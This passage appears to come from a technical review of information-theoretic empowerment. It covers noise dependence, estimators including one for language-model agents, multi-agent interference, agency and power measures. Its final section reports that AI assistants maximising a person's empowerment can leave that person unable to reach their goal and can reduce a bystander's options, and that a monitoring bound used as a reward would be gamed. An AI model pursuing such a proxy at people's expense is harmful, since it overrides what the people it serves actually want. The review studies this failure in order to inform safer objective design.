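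The empowerment calculated for a continuous system depends on the assumed amount of noise. If the sensor reading is the action plus noise, and both follow normal distributions, the mutual information between action and reading is ½ log₂(1 + r²), where r is the standard deviation of the action divided by that of the noise. It is 3.3 bits if r is 10 and 6.6 bits if r is 100. Empowerment values for continuous systems are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same noise and the same limits on the actions.

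In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) redefine empowerment as the logarithm of the volume of states that the agent can reach within a fixed time, which avoids the need to choose a noise level. They estimate this volume by simulating many control sequences and excluding those that end in a collision. In a simulated drone test on 100 maps, adding the measure to the training reward raised the success rate from 82 to 99 per cent. Unlike a channel capacity in bits, the measure depends on the units of measurement and can be negative.

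### Estimating empowerment in large systems

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, and the agent may not know how its world works. Jung and colleagues deal with the second problem by learning a model of the world from experience and calculating the capacity from simulated results. Because the model predicts the result of any action, even one the agent rarely takes, they can still maximise over the input distribution.

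Many newer methods skip the maximisation and estimate the information that passes under the agent's current policy. Belikov calls this on-policy empowerment. One way to estimate it is to train a second model to predict which action led from one state to the next. The more its predictions improve on those made from the policy alone, the more information the action must have left in the next state. The estimate is on average no higher than the on-policy value, which is no higher than the true empowerment. A low estimate can therefore come from a poor model or a repetitive policy as well as from a real lack of influence.

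Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply a related method to language models that browse websites or use software tools. Their algorithm, EELMA, converts text into lists of numbers and trains two networks to identify which of several candidate observations actually came later. One network encodes the current observation, with or without the action, and the other encodes the candidates. EELMA scores how well the two encodings match with the action and without it. The average difference between these scores estimates how much information the action gives about a later state. The paper calls this quantity effective empowerment, but it is an on-policy quantity, not a maximum.

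Song and colleagues tested EELMA on small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. When they described the same grid position in different ways, the direct method had a typical error of 0.302 bits, because it treated each wording as a new state, while EELMA's error was 0.048 bits. Separately, they used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the true maximum. As they added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below that maximum.

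Estimates learned from logged behaviour do not necessarily measure causal influence. In one of Belikov's examples, a dealer stacks random cards on a table, and a robot waves its left hand for a red card and its right hand for a black one. After k cards, anyone who looks at the stack can work out all k of the robot's movements. An estimator that compares the movements with the final state therefore gives k bits, even though, as in the unconnected-button example, the actions have no effect on the outcome.

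EELMA can make the same mistake. It uses states from several steps after the action, and the agent chooses its actions in between with the same goal in mind. Suppose the agent's instructions send it to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and it first writes down the room's name but never reads the note. The note predicts where the agent will end up, so the two share 1 bit of information in the logs, but changing the note would not change where the agent goes. EELMA does not take the goal as an input, so it cannot remove this bit. The direct calculation also uses conditional probabilities rather than interventions, so its agreement with EELMA does not rule out the problem.

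An estimate from logs measures causal flow only if it accounts for everything that affects both the action and the later state, such as the agent's goal and memory. If the logs do not record all of these factors, experimenters can replace some of the agent's actions with random ones and measure the later state.

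## What the number shows about agency, influence and power

If the causal network is right, a positive information flow means that setting the source to different values would change the target's distribution. Positive empowerment means that an agent has at least two courses of action with distinguishable effects on its sensors. Researchers have also used these quantities to study agency, power and influence between agents, but each use requires further assumptions.

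### Influence between agents

One agent can influence what another does or change its options, and either can happen without the other. In Capdepuy's bathroom problem, agents A and B stand outside a bathroom that holds only one agent. Each can stay where it is or try to go in or out, and they never act at the same time. While the bathroom is empty, each has 1 bit of empowerment. Once A goes in, A still has 1 bit because it can come out, but B has 0 because both of its actions leave it outside.

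If B was going to stay outside anyway, the flow from A's action to B's behaviour is 0 bits, even though A has removed B's only choice. Now suppose A stays outside and calls "go in" or "wait" with equal probability, and B always obeys. The flow from A's call to B's behaviour is then 1 bit, and B's empowerment is still 1 bit. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect on options, and treats a fall in a person's empowerment as a sign of reduced human agency.

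When agents act at the same time, each agent's empowerment depends on what the others do. Suppose a lamp lights if exactly one of two agents, A and B, presses a button, and A cannot see what B does. If B never presses, A controls the lamp completely and has 1 bit of empowerment. If B presses at random half the time, A has 0 bits. If B presses at random one time in ten, A has 0.53 bits. A's body and sensors are the same in all three cases. Capdepuy calls this effect interference. An empowerment value for one agent among several is therefore incomplete without an assumption about how the others act.

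Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own later state and everyone else's actions as noise. They approximate the system as linear around the path it would follow without control, and assume normally distributed actions and noise. With one action and one sensor reading per agent, their formula reduces to

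$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N+J}\right)$$

where S is the variance in the reading due to the agent's own actions, N is the variance of the sensor noise, and J is the variance due to the other agents. If S is 15 and N is 1, an agent has 2 bits of empowerment when alone. If the others add J = 4, it has 1 bit.

To find out how much the other agents add, an algorithm takes each agent in turn and chooses the distribution of actions that maximises that agent's empowerment, given the others' current distributions and a limit on its power. It repeats this until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing only its own distribution. When choosing its real actions, an "egoistic" agent moves towards states where its own empowerment is higher, and an "altruistic" agent moves towards states where a chosen partner's is higher. Both assume that the other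 agents do nothing while they choose.

Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and sense only its own angle. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger agent usually held its own pendulum upright and restrained the other through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could both get their pendulums upright, though each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When the right-hand agent was altruistic, the left-hand agent got its pendulum upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not have done so alone.

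The other simulation modelled a flock of 125 agents that tended to turn the same way as their neighbours. Without further control, the flock lined up and average empowerment fell, because no agent could easily change its own heading. When each agent also steered to increase its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a version with 100 agents, 99 acted to increase the empowerment of a single leader. They lined up, and the leader moved the opposite way.

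Agents that each seek empowerment can end up gaining little of it. Capdepuy simulated 1,000 agents on a grid, each of which moved to whichever neighbouring position offered the most empowerment. They ended up with 0.53 to 0.60 bits each, little more than the 0.40 bits they had when moving at random. An agent that moved to a better position often hemmed in its neighbours. When Capdepuy instead evolved the agents' behaviour to benefit the whole group, they reached 1.38 bits with the same sensors.

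In the pendulum and flock simulations, empowerment measures an agent's control over its own angle or heading, not its influence over the others. Shah and colleagues contrast empowerment with an earlier "social influence" reward, given to an agent for its causal effect on other agents' actions, and leave using empowerment for that purpose to future work. They build on channel capacity and cite Capdepuy's papers, but not Ay and Polani. Capdepuy's thesis uses Ay and Polani's account of causal flow but defines empowerment only through channel capacity.

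### Agency

Empowerment cannot show that an agent has goals, because it does not depend on the agent's controller. Two robots with the same body in the same situation have the same empowerment, even if one is looking for its charger and the other is moving aimlessly. A positive actual flow does not show goals either. A loose shutter has no goals, but if the wind holds it open half the time, 1 bit flows from the shutter to the brightness of the room behind it.

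A causal flow may still be necessary for some kinds of agency. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, prove this for a simple task, citing Ay and Polani for the idea of measuring flow by intervention. A fair coin toss W sets a challenge, a sensor records it in a memory M, the memory drives an action Q, and the action produces a response R:

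$$W \to M \to Q \to R$$

The regulator succeeds if R equals W. If it fails with a probability ε below one half, each of the three links must carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For example, a regulator that fails one time in ten needs at least 0.53 bits across each link. The bound holds because knowing the response leaves at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty about the challenge, so challenge and response share at least 1 − h(ε) bits. Information about the challenge cannot increase along the chain, so each link must carry at least that much.

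The result requires that the regulator cannot predict the challenge, that no single response works more than half the time, and that the challenge has no other route to the response. The noise at each link must also be independent, with no hidden common causes. A shell that protects an animal from every attack in the same way does not meet these conditions, because it works without any information about the attack.

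The same amount of information can also serve the opposite purpose. LuValle and colleagues compared two controllers with error rates of 10 per cent in the sensor, 5 per cent in the memory and 10 per cent in the actuator. One tried to match the challenge and the other tried to do the opposite. In both, the sensor, memory and actuator links carried 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits respectively, but the first controller succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time and the second 21.2 per cent.

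Causal exchange is also common in systems that have no task. LuValle and colleagues took a ring of 210 two-state cells, labelled ten of them the agent and the rest the environment, and gave each region its own update rule. They flipped single cells and traced the effects. In 1,625 of 2,000 pairs of rules, the flips had effects across the boundary and left a lasting trace inside the agent.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) restricts empowerment to action sequences whose total resource use is within the agent's initial budget. Suppose an agent on a long line can stay put using no energy or move one cell using one unit. Over two steps, it can reach five cells with a budget of 2, three with a budget of 1, and only its own cell with a budget of 0. Its "feasible empowerment" is 2.32, 1.58 and 0 bits, respectively. Tsiokos notes that the rule can be wrong if the agent gains resources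 on the way, because it uses only the initial budget.

Tsiokos checks the measure against two cases that could be mistaken for agency. A system that moves but has only one available action correctly scores 0 bits. In the other case, an external schedule determines what happens and the agent's actions have no effect. The score is 0 bits if the schedule is modeled as part of the environment, but 1 bit if it is wrongly modeled as the agent's choice. A positive value is therefore reliable only if the right variables are counted as actions.

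Even with the right variables, Tsiokos does not treat positive feasible empowerment as enough to make a system an agent. The system must also be able to keep itself within safe limits using actions its resources allow, and it must remain identifiable as the same object while its internal details change. None of these conditions involves goals. Tsiokos writes that "Empowerment is not a goal theory", since an aimless agent can have a lot of it and a highly goal-directed one very little. The paper takes empowerment from Klyubin and colleagues and capacity from Claude Shannon, and does not cite Ay and Polani.

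High empowerment does not require knowledge of the surroundings. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) gives the example of a robot that controls a light switch but does not know whether a hidden latch is open. Controlling more switches would increase the robot's empowerment, but it would still know nothing about the latch. A system that learns everything about its surroundings but cannot change them has an empowerment of 0.

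### Power

In ordinary speech, a powerful person can get what they want, but empowerment leaves out what the person wants. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) work out how far empowerment can still measure power. They consider a person who acts alongside a robot and pursues one of N possible goals, but the robot does not know which one. They build on the empowerment of Klyubin and colleagues and on Massey's directed information, again without citing Ay and Polani.

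Their measure of attainment is individual power, which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham introduced earlier in 2026. For each goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it. Then

$$\text{individual power} = \log_2 \sum_g C(g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ is at least 1, and larger values give more weight to goals that the person can attain reliably. If the person is certain to attain whichever of N goals they choose, their individual power is log₂ N. The definition also allows goals that take longer to be discounted, but the examples below leave out this discount.

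Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal G and the trajectory ξ, the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer who starts with no idea of the goal could learn about it by watching what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

$$B \le I(G;\xi) \le I(A\to\xi) \le \mathfrak{E}$$

where I(A → ξ) is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory, and 𝔈 is closed-loop empowerment over the whole trajectory. The floor B depends on individual power. Let q be 2 to the power of individual power, divided by N. When ζ is 1, q is the average probability of attainment. If q is above 1/N,

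$$B = \log_2 N - h(q) - (1-q)\log_2(N-1)$$

and otherwise B is 0.

Each inequality has a simple reason:

- **The floor.** An observer can guess that the person wanted whichever goal came about. The more reliably people attain their goals, the more often this guess is right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the error rate of a guess into a limit on the remaining uncertainty.
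- **Goal revelation and directed information.** The goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions convey. The two are equal if the person's choices involve no randomness once the goal is given.
- **Directed information and empowerment.** The person's real behaviour is one of the possibilities over which empowerment takes the maximum.

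The floor also requires that all goals are equally likely and that no trajectory satisfies two of them.

Suppose a panel has four buttons, each labelled with a different outcome, and a person presses the one labelled with the outcome they want. If the labels are right, the person always gets that outcome, and every quantity in the chain is 2 bits. If every label is wrong, the person never gets it, but empowerment is still 2 bits because the four buttons still have four different results. Goal revelation is also still 2 bits, because an observer who knows the wiring can work out the goal from the result. Only individual power and its floor fall when the labels are wrong.

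If the person learned the true wiring, they would again achieve every goal, without any change to the panel. Individual power therefore depends on what the person knows and how they act, as well as on what their surroundings allow.

In another of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person can have wide control over things unrelated to their goals. The person wants to enter one of four rooms, and there is also a board of seven switches that is irrelevant to that goal. The robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both, and the person has three steps. With the switches working, the person can flip any one of them or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible trajectories and 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors working, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits. A robot that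 maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and the person would be unable to enter any room.

| Situation | Probability of attaining the goal | Floor (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Directed information (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, right labels | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Buttons, wrong labels | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Doors respond | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
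| Switches respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

These examples are built to separate the measures. To compare the measures in less contrived settings, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. The outcomes were also the goals, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits.

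They then ranked the 50 states of each environment by each measure. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation, 0.62 between goal revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. The disagreements were also mostly small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

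However, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that this test favours agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no irrelevant switches, and the person knew what each action did, so there were no wrong labels. Even so, the correlations fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

An advantage of empowerment over individual power is that it can be calculated without a list of goals or a model of the person. Individual power requires both, and its value depends on the list chosen. The chain also implies that empowerment limits how often a person can attain their goal. With four equally likely goals that exclude one another, a person with 0 bits of empowerment can attain their goal at most 25 per cent of the time on average, which is no better than chance. With 1 bit, the formula for the floor puts the limit at about 81 per cent. Low empowerment is therefore good evidence that a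 person lacks power over such goals, but high empowerment is only weak evidence that they have it.

### Use as an objective for AI systems

Several research groups have proposed AI assistants that act to increase a person's empowerment, or a simpler stand-in for it, without having to work out what the person wants. The switchboard example shows how this can fail the person it is meant to help. It can also harm others. Yang and colleagues, cited by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, found that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of computer-generated environments.

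Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective on its own. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to prefer right labels to wrong ones. Maximising individual power raises the guaranteed minimum of goal revelation, but a robot could exploit the choice of which goals to count. Heitzig and Potham had argued for a softened maximisation of individual power added up over the long term.

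For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring a different lower bound on goal revelation, which also works when goals overlap. It needs only the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they are pursuing, p, and the average number of goals that an interaction satisfies, k:

$$I(G;\xi) \ge p\log_2\frac{p}{k/N} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-k/N}$$

With four goals, a success rate of 90 per cent and one goal satisfied per interaction, the bound is 1.37 bits. With the mislabelled buttons, the bound is still 0.42 bits even though the success rate is 0, so anyone who monitors the bound also has to check the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this bound, because using it as a reward would make it unreliable as a measurement.
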